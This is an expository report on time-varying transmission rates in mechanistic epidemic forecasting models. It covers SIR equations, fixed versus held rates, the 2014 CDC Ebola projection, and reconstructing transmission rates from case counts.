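# Time-varying parameters in mechanistic forecasting models

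## Mechanistic models, their rates and the drivers behind them

A mechanistic forecasting model is a set of equations that represent the processes behind some data, such as infection and recovery in an epidemic. Forecasters fit the equations to past data and then run them forward. Many of the coefficients in the equations are rates, such as how fast an infection passes between people or how fast the sick recover. Modellers have usually given each rate a constant value, but real rates change when schools close, people grow cautious, the weather changes or a new variant arrives. A model with a constant rate will then fit the past badly and produce inaccurate forecasts. A time-varying parameter is a coefficient that the modeller allows to change over time to account for such changes.

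Much of the work on the problem comes from epidemiology. *Conformalized Physics-Informed Weak Regression for Parameter Estimation in Epidemic Models* (2026) describes recovering a changing transmission rate from case counts as "the central inverse problem of epidemic monitoring". An inverse problem is one where you work back from effects to causes. Hydrologists who forecast river flow and biologists who forecast fish stocks face much the same difficulty. Forecasters who let a rate vary have to estimate it from noisy data and then guess how it will change next. Whether that is worth the trouble depends largely on how fast the rate changes and how far ahead the forecast extends.

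### The SIR equations

The standard epidemic model goes back to Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*. It divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infectious and Z who are "removed", meaning that they have recovered or died. In modern notation, with a transmission rate that may change:

dS/dt = −β(t) S I / N

dI/dt = β(t) S I / N − γ I

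dZ/dt = γ I

Each left-hand side is a speed, the number of people per day by which a group grows or shrinks. The transmission rate β(t) is the number of new infections that one infectious person would cause per day if everyone else were susceptible. Multiplying by I gives the total for all infectious people, and multiplying by S/N discounts the contacts wasted on people who can no longer catch the disease. The recovery rate γ is the rate at which infectious people leave their group, so that 1/γ is the average length of the infectious period. (Most authors write R for the removed group, and the model takes its name from that letter. Z, after the z in the 1927 paper, avoids a clash with the reproduction number below.)

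A common extension, the SEIR model, adds an exposed group E between S and I for people who have caught the infection but cannot yet pass it on.

Kermack and McKendrick started from a more general theory, in which infectiousness could depend on how long ago a person had fallen ill. The simple equations, without the "(t)", appeared as a special case under the heading "Constant Rates". Neither version let the rates depend on the calendar date, which is the kind of change this report covers.

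Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Instantaneous and Mechanistic Reproduction Numbers*, define β as the average number of contacts an infectious person has per unit of time, multiplied by the chance that a contact with a susceptible person transmits the disease. β therefore halves if everyone halves their contacts, and doubles if a variant spreads twice as easily per contact. *Physics-Informed Regression* (2025) notes that SIR-type models generally take β to be constant, even though it depends on both the properties of the virus and the amount of physical contact between people. The recovery rate is more stable. Goldwasser and colleagues let only β vary and keep the parameters behind the waiting times constant because they are mainly biological. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Inverse Reconstruction of Time-Varying Transmission Rates*, also let the vaccination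 and death rates change in their influenza models.

Two more quantities follow from the equations. Dividing the second one by I gives the growth rate,

r(t) = β(t) S/N − γ,

the proportion by which the number of infectious people changes per day. While β and S barely move, new infections per day grow at this same rate. The reproduction number,

R(t) = β(t) S / (γN),

is the average number of people one infectious person goes on to infect if conditions stay as they are at time t. The two are linked by r = γ(R − 1), so infections grow when R is above 1 and shrink when it is below. Epidemiologists also have another definition of R(t), which starts from how today's infections relate to earlier ones and needs no compartments at all. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it agrees with the formula above as long as everyone in the population is equally likely to meet everyone else.

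For example, if γ = 0.2 per day (an average infectious period of five days), β = 0.3 per day, and nearly everyone is susceptible, then R is 1.5, r is 0.1 per day, and cases double in about seven days.

### States, parameters and drivers

A lot of confusion about "changing" models goes away once we separate three things that can change. Dietze (2017), in *Prediction in ecology*, offers a general equation that does this well:

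Y(t+1) = f( Y(t), X(t) | θ + α ) + ε

Y is the state of the system, which the model's equations update from one step to the next. In the SIR model, S, I and Z are states. X is a driver, an outside influence such as temperature or the school calendar. The parameters are θ, the average values of the coefficients, and α, the deviation from the average at a particular time or place. The last term, ε, is the error in each predicted step. Dietze stresses that the parameters of most ecological models are empirical estimates, not physical constants. The α term is for variation that is visible in the data but that neither the internal dynamics nor a measured driver can yet explain. A time-varying β will often be this kind of variation. If someone does find the driver, forecasting Y from X also requires a forecast of X.

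The hard case is the falling number of susceptible people. Suppose β stays at 0.3 for the whole epidemic. As people catch the disease and recover, S drops, and each infectious person meets fewer people who can still catch it. Once S/N has fallen to two thirds, R(t) is 0.3 × (2/3) / 0.2 = 1 and the epidemic starts to decline. R(t) has fallen substantially even though β is constant. Because S is a state that the equations already track, the model predicts the peak with constant rates.

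Now suppose that nearly everyone is still susceptible but people cut their contacts until β is 0.2. R is again 1 and r is again 0, so at that moment the two epidemics have the same growth rate. Infections in the first must then decline, because S can only keep falling. In the second, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so infections will grow again if β returns to 0.3.

Epidemiologists may have been mixing up these two cases since the first paper. Kermack and McKendrick illustrated the constant-rate model with weekly deaths from plague in Bombay between December 1905 and July 1906, and their curve roughly followed the rise and fall. They warned that their assumptions did not strictly hold and that readers should not infer the values of the constants from the fit. In *The model of Kermack and McKendrick for the plague epidemic in Bombay*, Bacaër (2012) calls this the most reproduced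 figure in books on mathematical epidemiology and argues that it is a bad example. Constant parameters fit the curve only at quite unrealistic values, and reports from the time show that plague in Bombay followed a marked seasonal pattern every year from 1897 until at least 1911. Bacaër concludes that the season, not a shortage of susceptible people, ended the 1906 epidemic. The yearly recurrence seems to me the stronger evidence, because a single wave fits either explanation.

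### How rates change

Cazelles, Champagne and Dureau (2018), in *Accounting for non-stationarity in epidemiology by embedding time-varying parameters in stochastic models*, use "non-stationarity" to mean that the characteristics of the epidemic process change over time, so the past is not a fair sample of the future. These changes take a few different shapes, some of which are much easier for a forecaster to extend into the future than others.

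Seasonal cycles are the easiest drivers to use in a forecast. Jackson, Mangtani and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of School Holidays on Transmission of Varicella Zoster Virus*, used family-doctor consultations for chickenpox in England and Wales from 1967 to 2008 to estimate the rate of effective contact between two individuals. It was 22–31% lower in the summer holiday than in term time. Next year's holiday dates are already known, so a forecaster can plan for a drop like that.

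A slow drift in transmission does not follow such a calendar. In *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019) tracked transmission in the Western Area of Sierra Leone during the West African Ebola epidemic. Their median estimate of the reproduction number was 2.9 in the second week of August 2014, 1.3 in early November, 0.9 in early December and 0.3 in early February 2015. The early estimates are very uncertain (the 90% interval for that August week runs from 1.2 to 6.9), but the downward trend is clear enough. The disease had reached only a small proportion of the population, so the decline reflects a fall in β rather than a shortage of susceptible people.

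Rates can also drop in sudden steps. Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring change points in the COVID-19 spreading reveals the effectiveness of interventions*, fitted an SIR model with step changes to German case counts up to 21 April 2020. The estimated transmission rate fell from 0.43 to 0.25 per day around 6 March, to 0.15 around 15 March and to 0.09 around 23 March. Germany cancelled large public events around 9 March, closed schools and many shops on 16 March, and banned most gatherings on 23 March. The first two steps slowed the epidemic's growth, and the third ended it by bringing the transmission rate below the recovery rate. The dates match well, but the 95% interval for the first step, 2 to 9 March, lies almost entirely before the cancellations, so some people may have begun to keep apart before the government acted. In the team's simulations, spreading a change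 over one, seven or fourteen days gave fairly similar case numbers if the middle of the change fell on the same day, so modelling a gradual change as a step makes little difference.

Finally, a rate can respond to the epidemic itself. Wang and Wang point out that transmission may already have fallen by the time case numbers look alarming, because people have noticed and taken precautions. In this case I, a state of the model, partly causes the change in the rate, so the distinction between driver and state is less clear.

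Detecting a change in a rate does not establish its cause. Between November 2010 and February 2011, the United Kingdom had an unexpected third wave of pandemic H1N1 influenza, even though few people were still susceptible. Cazelles and colleagues recount that modellers explained the wave by a substantial rise in transmissibility, which could have come from the virus adapting to humans, the very cold winter, or both.

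### Mechanistic, statistical and semi-mechanistic models

A purely statistical model does not represent susceptible people or recovery. One of the simplest is the AR(1) model, which Funk and colleagues used as a comparison for their Ebola forecasts. In this model, this week's underlying level of cases is last week's level times a coefficient φ, plus random noise, and the reported count scatters around that level. Doctors measure the infectious period, 1/γ, by following patients, but they could not measure φ that way because it summarises how the series has behaved.

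This matters most when predicting the effects of an intervention. *Informing policy via dynamic models* (2024), a study of cholera in Haiti, separates "associative" models, which learn relationships between variables, from mechanistic ones, which build in a known scientific property of the system. It then cites the Lucas critique, an argument from economics that historical associations are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy because the policy may change the system that produced them. In an SIR model, one can at least halve β and see what follows. The study also reports that machine-learning methods sometimes forecast epidemics better than mechanistic models do. A model with the right mechanism can still forecast poorly, particularly if one of its rates has changed.

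Semi-mechanistic models are a compromise, and Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2018) explain why people want them in *Real-time forecasting of infectious disease dynamics with a stochastic semi-mechanistic model*. During the Ebola epidemic, the biology was known, but nobody could say in real time how much transmission took place in homes, in hospitals or at funerals, or how well the control measures worked. The team therefore kept the compartments, with realistic incubation and infectious periods, and let the transmission rate β follow a daily random walk to represent everything else.

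The resulting model can fit almost any case curve, which is useful but risky. The 2018 paper acknowledges that a flexible β can hide mistakes in the rest of the model. A randomly wandering β improves the description of the past, but it contains no mechanism for predicting a rise or a fall before it happens, so the forecaster still needs an assumption about the future.

### Fixed rates and held rates

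The most common assumption is that the rate stays constant over the forecast, but "constant rate" can mean two things. A fixed rate has a single value for both the fitted history and the forecast. A held rate is estimated as changing over the fitted history, then kept at its latest value for the forecast. Both give a constant β in the forecast, but the values differ because a fixed rate has to compromise between old and new conditions.

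The 2019 Ebola study used both fixed and held rates. One of its comparison models was an SEIR model with a fixed transmission rate for the entire outbreak. The main model let β vary from day to day during the fit. In several versions, the team then held β at its final value and simulated up to ten weeks ahead. Funk and colleagues call this the "no change" hypothesis in the earlier paper. Its weakness is that the forecast relies on the last estimate of β, which the data support least. Some versions therefore held β at an average over the last few weeks, and others let it continue to vary during the forecast.

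The epidemic from earlier, with γ = 0.2 and β = 0.3 per day, can now serve as a running example. From day 0 on, let β fall by 0.005 per day:

β(t) = 0.3 − 0.005t

The population is large enough for S/N to stay close to 1, so that any slowdown comes from β alone. The growth rate is then r(t) = 0.1 − 0.005t. It starts at 0.1 per day and reaches zero on day 20, when β equals γ. (The rule cannot run for ever, since β would hit zero on day 60.)

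On day 10, the true β is 0.25, and a forecaster with perfect data who uses a held rate would carry that value forward. If the forecaster instead used a fixed rate, estimated by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the number of infectious people over those ten days, the rate would be 0.275, the value β had on day 5.

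## How a fixed rate misleads a forecast

By day 20 of the running example, growth has just stopped and the number of infectious people is about 2.7 times its day-0 level. By then, the fixed and held rates lead to very different forecasts.

A forecaster who fits one constant to those 20 days gets β = 0.25, the value it had on day 10. This gives r = 0.05 per day, so the forecast is that infections will double in 14 days. Holding β at its latest value, 0.2, gives a forecast of no change, which is correct if β stops falling. If β keeps falling by 0.005 per day, the number of infectious people drops to 0.61 of its present level in 14 days.

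The table gives the number of infectious people as a multiple of the day-20 level.

| Days ahead | Fixed rate | Held rate | Truth if β keeps falling | Truth if β stays at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.42 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 14 | 2.01 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 28 | 4.06 | 1 | 0.14 | 1 |

A fixed rate can cause three errors in a forecast. The fitted rate averages over past conditions that no longer hold, the fit distorts other parameters to compensate for the missing change in the rate, and the error in the growth rate compounds over the forecast horizon. Estimating a time-varying rate and holding its latest value constant from then on avoids the averaging, but the errors still compound if the rate keeps changing.

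### An average of old conditions

r = 0.05 describes the last 20 days quite well, since infections grew by that much per day on average. The fitted line is 18% too high on days 0 and 20 and 8% too low on day 10. Ordinary reporting noise could easily hide gaps of that size, even though β has fallen by a third. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a rate has stayed constant.

The average still misleads the forecast after the peak. Suppose β keeps falling and the forecaster refits the model on day 40 with all the data. The fixed rate is now 0.2, so the model predicts a plateau, while infections are halving every week.

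Averaging a changing rate into a fixed one does little harm early in an outbreak, when the rate has not changed much. *Changing Burial Practices Explain Temporal Trends in the 2014 Ebola Outbreak* (2017) compared a model that includes behaviour change with a reduced version without it. The two performed similarly at first, but the reduced model could not reproduce the data after new cases peaked, and it generally mispredicted the outbreak's final size. The fuller model's projections improved significantly only once growth was no longer exponential.

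O’Dea and Drake (2022), in *A semi-parametric, state-space compartmental model with time-dependent parameters*, relay an argument that simple statistical models adapt readily to the latest observations, while epidemiological models adapt less readily and so make systematic errors when the data are non-stationary. One remedy is to let transmission change over time. Ward, Deardon and Schmidt (2025), in *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections*, report that models in which transmission falls in response to rising case numbers have fitted outbreaks of COVID-19, Ebola and foot-and-mouth disease better than models that ignore behaviour. Hong, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, cite a review which found that only 38% of 276 studies modelling COVID-19 interventions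 tried to include behaviour.

### Distorted values elsewhere in the model

If a forecaster fixes β but leaves other parameters free, the fit can look much better and still be wrong. With β fixed at 0.3, growth can reach zero by day 20 only if S/N has fallen to two thirds. Suppose the city has a million people and has counted 3,000 infections. To fit the data, the model must assume either a population at risk of only 9,000 or about 330,000 true infections, of which the city has counted fewer than one in a hundred. In both cases, the model predicts that the epidemic will die away because too few people are left to infect, but a return of β to 0.3 would restart it. The forecast is therefore too optimistic, whereas the averaging made it too pessimistic.

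Something similar seems to have happened with Ebola in Liberia. *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* fitted logistic curves to the cumulative number of cases, using reports up to 23 October 2014. A logistic curve has a constant initial growth rate and slows as the total nears a fixed final size. The fit correctly indicated that exponential growth was over, and it put the final size at about 0.1–0.12% of the population of 4.3 million, or roughly 4,300 to 5,200 cases. Liberia eventually reported 10,678, according to *2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* (2016) from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The final-size parameter was a substitute for a fall in transmission, and the paper concluded that modellers should treat the effective number of susceptible people as changing.

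Parameters can also compensate for a missing route of transmission. In *Modeling Post-death Transmission of Ebola*, Weitz and Dushoff (2015) studied infections that people catch from the bodies of the dead, often at funerals. They found that many combinations of transmission before and after death would produce an epidemic that grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 21 days. In three of their examples, 27%, 58% and 87% of transmission happens after death, yet the growth curves are practically identical. The reproduction numbers in these examples range from about 2.1 to 2.3, compared with 1.95 in a model with no transmission after death. All of these models would forecast equally well while conditions stay the same, but their forecasts would differ sharply once burial teams start work.

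### Compounding and the single wave

An error in the growth rate compounds over time, while an error in today's level stays the same in percentage terms. If a forecast starts 18% too high but uses the right growth rate, it is still 18% too high a month later. If the growth rate is 0.05 per day too high, the forecast is too high by a factor of about 2 after 14 days, 4 after 28 and 16 after 56.

In the SIR equations, such growth eventually stops because the growth rate, βS/N − γ, depends on how many people are still susceptible. If β and γ are constant, immunity lasts for life and there are no births, S can only fall, so the growth rate can only fall too. It starts positive, reaches zero when S/N = γ/β and then stays negative, so infections rise to one peak and then decline for good. The same is true if β changes but never rises.

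A second wave can start only when βS/N rises back above γ. This happens if β rises or the susceptible share of the population grows, which it can do even when every rate is constant. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2 again, a single wave infects about 58% of the population and leaves 42% susceptible, and infections can grow again only when that share is back above 67%. If people lose their immunity at a constant rate, after a year on average, reaching 67% takes about seven months. If the only new susceptible people are babies, and births add 2% to the population each year, it takes about 28 years. Births matter much more for a very contagious disease. With a reproduction number of 15 in a fully susceptible population, the threshold is only 7%, and births supply that in about three and a half years. In each case the infection also has to survive at a low level in the meantime or return from outside.

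Waves only a few months apart suggest a change in the transmission rate β, unless immunity is very short. Hong and colleagues' model produces such waves even with lasting immunity and no births, because people relax their precautions when infections fall. A constant-rate model with lasting immunity cannot forecast such a wave, however well it fitted the previous one. Hong and colleagues recount that COVID-19 case forecasts in the United States, made with far better models, also missed the rapid rise at the start of the winter 2020 wave.

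### The projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases

In September 2014, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the CDC published the best-known projection that assumed conditions would not change. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, they projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 Ebola cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for under-reporting. Their model, EbolaResponse, was an Excel spreadsheet.

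The spreadsheet moved people from susceptible through incubating and infectious to recovered, and sorted patients into three groups. Someone ill at home without effective isolation infected 0.3 people per day, or 1.8 over a six-day infectious period. A hospital patient infected 0.12 people in total, and a patient in a safer home or community setting, with safe burial if needed, infected 0.18. The share of patients in each group largely determined the course of the epidemic. In Liberia in August, 10% were in hospital and 8% in the safer settings, giving a reproduction number of about 1.5.

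The team adjusted the shares, the daily risks and the number of imported cases until, judged by eye, the modelled curve matched reported cases up to late August. They set the correction factor at 2.5 by comparing the number of hospital beds the model implied with experts' estimates of the number in use. The shares could change every 30 days during the fit, so this was closer to a held rate than a fixed one, and averaging over old conditions was not the main problem.

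The model's short-range estimates were close to the reported counts. It estimated 2,618 cases in Liberia for 9 September, against 2,407 reported, and 1,505 in Sierra Leone for 13 September, against 1,620 reported. The long-range error came from compounding. The model put the two countries' total at about 8,000 on 30 September, and growing from there to 550,000 in 112 days takes about six doublings, or one about every 18 days. With a doubling time of 30 days, the same starting figure would have led to about 106,000.

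By 21 January 2015, the day after the projection's end date, Liberia had reported 8,478 cases and Sierra Leone 10,340, according to the US aid agency USAID (2015). The CDC's uncorrected projection of 550,000 was about 29 times their combined total. AP's *CDC's top modeler makes estimates and courts controversy* gives a factor of 65, but it compares the corrected projection with reported cases. By April 2016, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea, the three countries with widespread transmission, had reported 28,616 cases in all. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review of 66 studies by Chretien et al., found that most forecasts predicted many more cases than occurred.

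The headlines left out the other scenarios. If about 70% of patients were in hospital or a safer setting by late December, the model projected that the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January. By the team's figures, this would lower the reproduction number to about 0.65. The team also estimated the effect of delay, using a scenario in which hospitals took in 70% of patients within 90 days. Before any correction, starting on 23 September gave a peak of 1,335 new cases per day, and starting on 23 October gave a peak of 4,178. With a start on 22 November, daily cases had reached 10,184 by 20 January.

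Defenders of the projection say it was never a forecast of what would happen. CDC's *Questions and Answers*, issued with the paper, stated that the researchers had assumed current transmission conditions would continue, and called the estimates "a warning and a call to action". *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, a later review by Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, describes the early estimates as a worst case and counts them among the reasons US officials recommended a rapid increase in aid. Keiji Fukuda of the World Health Organization told the AP that the figure had "galvanized countries". Aaron King, a researcher at the University of Michigan, took the opposite view, that people lose confidence in public health when officials raise an alarm and the prediction fails.

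The defence is partly fair, since the paper stated its condition plainly and predicted that the higher figures would become very unlikely as aid arrived. But "no further aid" does not mean "no change in transmission", because people who watch their neighbours die may change how they nurse the sick and bury the dead. The paper itself listed such spontaneous changes as a limitation, and suggested that a limit of about three months might suit such projections better. Its own projection ran for almost five months beyond the last data. So 550,000 was probably too high even without the extra aid. In January 2015, CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) attributed the improved outlook to treatment units, home care kits, education and "significant behavioral change". It is also hard to say how much the projection itself contributed to the response, because governments had announced commitments before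 it appeared.

### Narrow intervals around the wrong number

The range from 550,000 to 1.4 million reflects only uncertainty about under-reporting. It does not account for a change in transmission, which was much more uncertain.

A formal statistical interval can have the same gap. In the running example, suppose each daily count carries random noise of about 10%. The usual 95% interval for a fixed growth rate, estimated over the first 20 days, then runs from about 0.04 to 0.06 per day. This puts the forecast for two weeks ahead between 1.7 and 2.3 times the present level, while the true figure is 1 or 0.61. The calculation treats every departure from the straight line as noise around a constant rate, so the interval reflects how precisely the data determine the average rate but not the possibility that the rate has changed. More accurate case counts would narrow the interval, but it would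 still be centred on the wrong value.

Common fitting methods can make intervals even narrower, including when the rate is constant. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three noise levels and fitted a deterministic model, in which chance plays no part in transmission. When they fitted it to cumulative case counts, intervals that should have contained the true reproduction number 99% of the time did so only about 25% of the time. Each cumulative total includes all earlier reporting errors, so the points are not independent, and adding up the counts also smooths out the noise. Among the Ebola estimates that Chretien et al. reviewed, intervals from cumulative counts were typically about 85% narrower than those from weekly counts and similar data.

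King and colleagues point out that a deterministic model also makes uncertainty grow too slowly with the forecast horizon. They recommend fitting stochastic models, which include random variation in transmission itself, to the raw counts. Their stochastic model gave a much wider uncertainty band for Sierra Leone, and the band widened with time. This helps, but random variation around a constant rate still differs from a rate that drifts downwards for months.

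Wide intervals are not always safe either. In the Sierra Leone forecasts by Funk and colleagues, the fixed-rate model missed the downturn even though its intervals were much wider than those of the model with a changing rate. Its intervals were probably wider because the fit attributed a trend to noise.

King and colleagues suggest simulating data from the fitted model and comparing them with the real series, which can reveal some of these problems. Their simulated outbreaks for Guinea and Liberia varied much more from week to week than the actual counts did. The model had needed extra randomness to match fairly smooth data, which suggests that its structure was missing something.

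## Working out the past rate from case counts, and what the counts cannot show

A forecaster who no longer treats β as fixed has to estimate it for each past day. Nobody observes β directly, but the SIR equations link it to numbers that people can count. With perfect counts, a little algebra would give a history of β, but other histories would fit the same counts. Real counts are also noisy, late and incomplete.

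### The direct formula

Let i be the number of new infections per day. In the SIR model, i equals βSI/N, so the equation for infectious people becomes dI/dt = i − γI. Rearranging gives a calculation in three steps:

i(t) = dI/dt + γ I(t)

S(t) = S(0) − ∫ i dt, from day 0 to day t

β(t) = N i(t) / ( S(t) I(t) )

Adding the day's recoveries to the day's change in I gives the new infections, i. Subtracting all new infections since day 0 from the starting number of susceptible people gives S, and the analyst can then solve for β. When health authorities count new infections rather than infectious people, as they more often do, the analyst starts with i and runs dI/dt = i − γI forward to find I.

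If a town of 100,000 people has 80,000 susceptible people, 1,000 infectious people and 240 new infections a day, then β = 100,000 × 240 / (80,000 × 1,000) = 0.3 per day. If γ is 0.2 per day, 200 people recover each day, so the number of infectious people grows by 40, or 4%, in a day.

Now suppose that only 60,000 people are susceptible and all the other numbers are the same. The formula then gives β = 0.4. Both cases have a reproduction number of 1.2 and the same growth over the next few days, but their forecasts separate later. Infections stop growing when S reaches 66,667 if β = 0.3, which takes 13,333 more infections, and when S reaches 50,000 if β = 0.4, which takes 10,000. The analyst can work out only the product βS/N from the counts, here 0.24 per day, and needs a separate figure for S to find β.

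### Tests on measles and influenza

Fine and Clarkson applied a version of this calculation to measles in 1982, using two-week steps. *Recovering the time-dependent transmission rate from infection data* (Pollicott, Wang and Weiss, 2009) shows more generally that an SIR model can reproduce nearly any epidemic curve if β may change freely. For any smooth, positive curve of infectious people and any recovery rate γ, some β(t) makes the model follow the curve exactly, provided the curve never falls by a proportion of γ per day or more. A faster fall would require a negative number of new infections.

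Their formula uses the starting value β(0) instead of S(0), which is often hard to know. But choosing β(0) is equivalent to choosing S(0), because S/N equals (r + γ)/β on day 0. In the town above, setting β(0) = 0.3 is the same as assuming that 80% of people are susceptible. Infinitely many curves β(t) fit the same data, one for each β(0) below a certain limit. Above that limit, the model would run out of susceptible people before the data end. Hadeler published a version in 2011 that starts from S(0), along with a formula for counts of new cases.

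In the journal version of their paper, *Extracting the time-dependent transmission rate from infection data* (2012), the same team applied the method to monthly measles cases in England and Wales from 1948 to 1956. They tried starting values of the rate, β(0), that differed more than threefold. In every case, the reconstructed rate was lowest in July or August, during the school holidays, and highest in January or September, just after children returned. But the long-term trend depended on β(0). The rate stayed level over the years with low starting values and climbed steeply with the highest. Mummert's *Studying the Recovery Procedure for the Time-dependent Transmission Rate(s) in Epidemic Models* (2013) applied the procedure to six influenza seasons and found a dominant yearly cycle.

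Nobody knows the true β in a real epidemic, so Jagan, deJonge and colleagues (2020) measured the errors on simulated data in *Fast estimation of time-varying infectious disease transmission rates*. They simulated a disease like measles in a city of a million people, with weekly reports and a transmission rate that rises and falls by 8% over the year. With perfect counts for 20 years, the typical error of their best method was about 0.2%. Fine and Clarkson's method was off by 34% because it ignores susceptible people who die of other causes, so the calculated S grows without limit and the calculated β sinks towards zero. When the team added random variation in transmission and assumed that only a quarter of infections were reported, the best method's error rose to about 6%.

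Wrong inputs caused much larger errors in the estimates of β than noise did. Misjudging the reporting probability by 7% put β off by more than 30%. In these simulations, only about 50,000 people are susceptible at any time, and about 38,000 catch the disease each year, so a 7% error in the number of infections adds roughly 2,500 people to the error in S every year.

An error in S(0) also lasts a long time, because it shrinks only as people die. It takes about 58 years to shrink by a factor of ten, while an error in I(0) takes five weeks. Jagan and colleagues found a way to correct S(0) for diseases that return in regular epidemics. S should be about the same at two peaks that fall at the same point in the cycle, so they run the calculation from the first such peak to the last, use the final S as the new S(0), and repeat until the value settles. This method needs at least two peaks, so it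 can't be used for a new outbreak with a single wave.

Wang and Wang tested how much the reconstructed β depends on the choice of compartments. They used US reports of influenza-like illness between 2013 and 2018 and eight models that differed in whether they included lasting immunity, an exposed group and vaccination. The peaks and troughs of β came at nearly the same times in all eight, but β was higher in models with an exposed group or vaccination. Vaccination leaves fewer people who can easily catch the disease, so it takes a higher β to produce the same number of cases.

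They conclude that the method is robust enough for routine use, including short-term forecasting. All eight models used the same case curve and the same seven-day infectious period, so their agreement on timing is weaker evidence than it seems. Reported cases were probably also too small a share of the population to change S much in any of them. The differences in level matter in practice because a β from one of these models would give the wrong growth rate in another.

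### The renewal formula

Many epidemiologists skip β and estimate R(t) directly by comparing today's infections with earlier ones:

R(t) = i(t) / [ g(1) i(t−1) + g(2) i(t−2) + g(3) i(t−3) + … ]

The weight g(k) is the share of transmission that happens k days after a person's own infection. The weights add up to 1 and form the generation interval distribution. Suppose 20% of transmission happens after one day, 50% after two and 30% after three. If there were 100, 110 and 120 infections on the previous three days, the weighted sum is 0.2 × 120 + 0.5 × 110 + 0.3 × 100 = 109. With 131 new infections today, R is 131/109, or about 1.2.

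The formula does not contain S, so an analyst can use it without knowing how many people are susceptible. For the same reason, the analyst cannot use it to distinguish a fall in β from a fall in S.

With even mixing and the correct weights, this R(t) equals the βS/(γN) of the SIR model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this by following the people who caught the infection k days ago. Each of them who is still infectious infects βS/N others today. Adding up the chances of still being infectious over every k gives the average infectious period, 1/γ, and multiplying this by βS/N gives βS/(γN). In the SIR model, the weighted sum of past infections is γI, so R is i/(γI). For the town, that is 240/200 = 1.2, the same as before.

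Goldwasser and colleagues show that the generation interval depends on a model of the disease, although analysts often treat it as a neutral input. Each weight g(k) is the chance of being infectious k days after infection, divided by the average infectious period. Suppose infections grow by 4% a day and the infectious period averages five days. R is 1.2 if people recover at a constant rate, as in the SIR model, but only 1.10 if everyone is infectious for exactly five days, because transmission then happens earlier on average.

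Another version, the case reproduction number, is the average number of people that someone infected on day t goes on to infect. It starts to fall before an intervention begins, because people infected a few days earlier are still infectious when it starts. The version in the formula above is therefore better for dating the effect of a policy.

### Noise and the cost of smoothing

The direct formula uses dI/dt, which is very sensitive to noise in the counts. Suppose each daily count of infectious people in the town has a random error of 5%, or about 50 people. The true change from one day to the next is 40, but the difference between two counts has an error of about 70. The estimate of new infections is then 240 give or take 70. This error of about 30% carries over to β, which could easily come out anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4.

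Comparing counts that are further apart reduces the noise but averages β over a longer period, so the estimate is out of date if β is changing. The table shows both effects for the town, with β falling by 0.005 per day as in the running example.

| Days between the two counts | Typical random error in β | Error from using the average as today's β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.003 |
| 7 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
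| 14 | 0.006 | 0.035 |
| 28 | 0.003 | 0.07 |

With a gap of a week, the two errors are about equal. As the gap grows beyond a week, the estimate looks more precise but gets worse.

Calculating the transmission rate from counts of new infections requires no derivative in the SIR model, but it does once an exposed group is added. Wang and Wang assume that people are counted when they develop symptoms, so they need the slope of the case curve to work back to the time of infection. Pollicott and colleagues' formula for an SEIR model with births contains a third derivative. Jagan and colleagues point out that noise also matters more when there are few infections, as is common between epidemics, because small absolute errors then cause large changes in the ratio i/I.

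Demongeot, Griette and Magal (2020), in *SI epidemic model applied to COVID-19 data in mainland China*, forced their model through every daily point of the cumulative case count. The fit was perfect, but the estimated transmission rate swung between positive and negative values. Averaging daily cases over a week still left large swings, and the rate eventually turned negative. A 50-day smoothing window gave reasonable values once they also corrected I at each step.

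Replacing the data with a fitted S-shaped growth curve, the option they preferred, gave the smoothest result. Such a curve makes β fall smoothly regardless of what happened from day to day, so the shape of the estimate comes largely from the choice of curve.

Jagan and colleagues smoothed the estimated β itself by fitting local curves to about 53 weekly points at a time. This reduced the error to about 3%, as long as more than a fifth of infections were reported. The long window suits a gentle seasonal cycle, but it would probably spread a sudden drop, such as one caused by a lockdown, over months.

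### Different rates with the same fit

A parameter is identifiable if the available data could determine it, given the model. When β may change freely, several other parameters are not. In the town, the following assumptions all produce 240 new infections a day, growing by 4% a day:

| Recovery rate γ | Susceptible people | β | R | Growth per day if β halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80,000 | 0.30 | 1.2 | −8% |
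| 0.2 | 60,000 | 0.40 | 1.2 | −8% |
| 0.1 | 80,000 | 0.175 | 1.4 | −3% |

The last column shows why γ matters for policy. If people halve their contacts, infections halve in about 9 days when γ is 0.2 and in about 23 days when it is 0.1. An analyst could not tell from the earlier counts which to expect.

Demongeot and colleagues found the same with the Chinese data. They call it "hopeless" to estimate the infectious period from reported cases with this type of model, because several values give exactly the same fit. The counts set only an upper limit of about seven days on the average infectious period, since reported cases fell by about 14% a day late in the epidemic, and the number of infectious people cannot fall faster than people recover. (The paper gives the limit as 3.3 days, but its own expression, 1/0.14, comes to about 7.) The assumed period hardly affected the day on which R passed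 through 1.

The reporting fraction is just as hard to determine. In the same study, any value from about 4 in 100,000 to 100% gave an identical fit. When the fraction is constant, it multiplies i and I equally and cancels in i/I. It then affects β only through S, because unreported infections also use up susceptible people.

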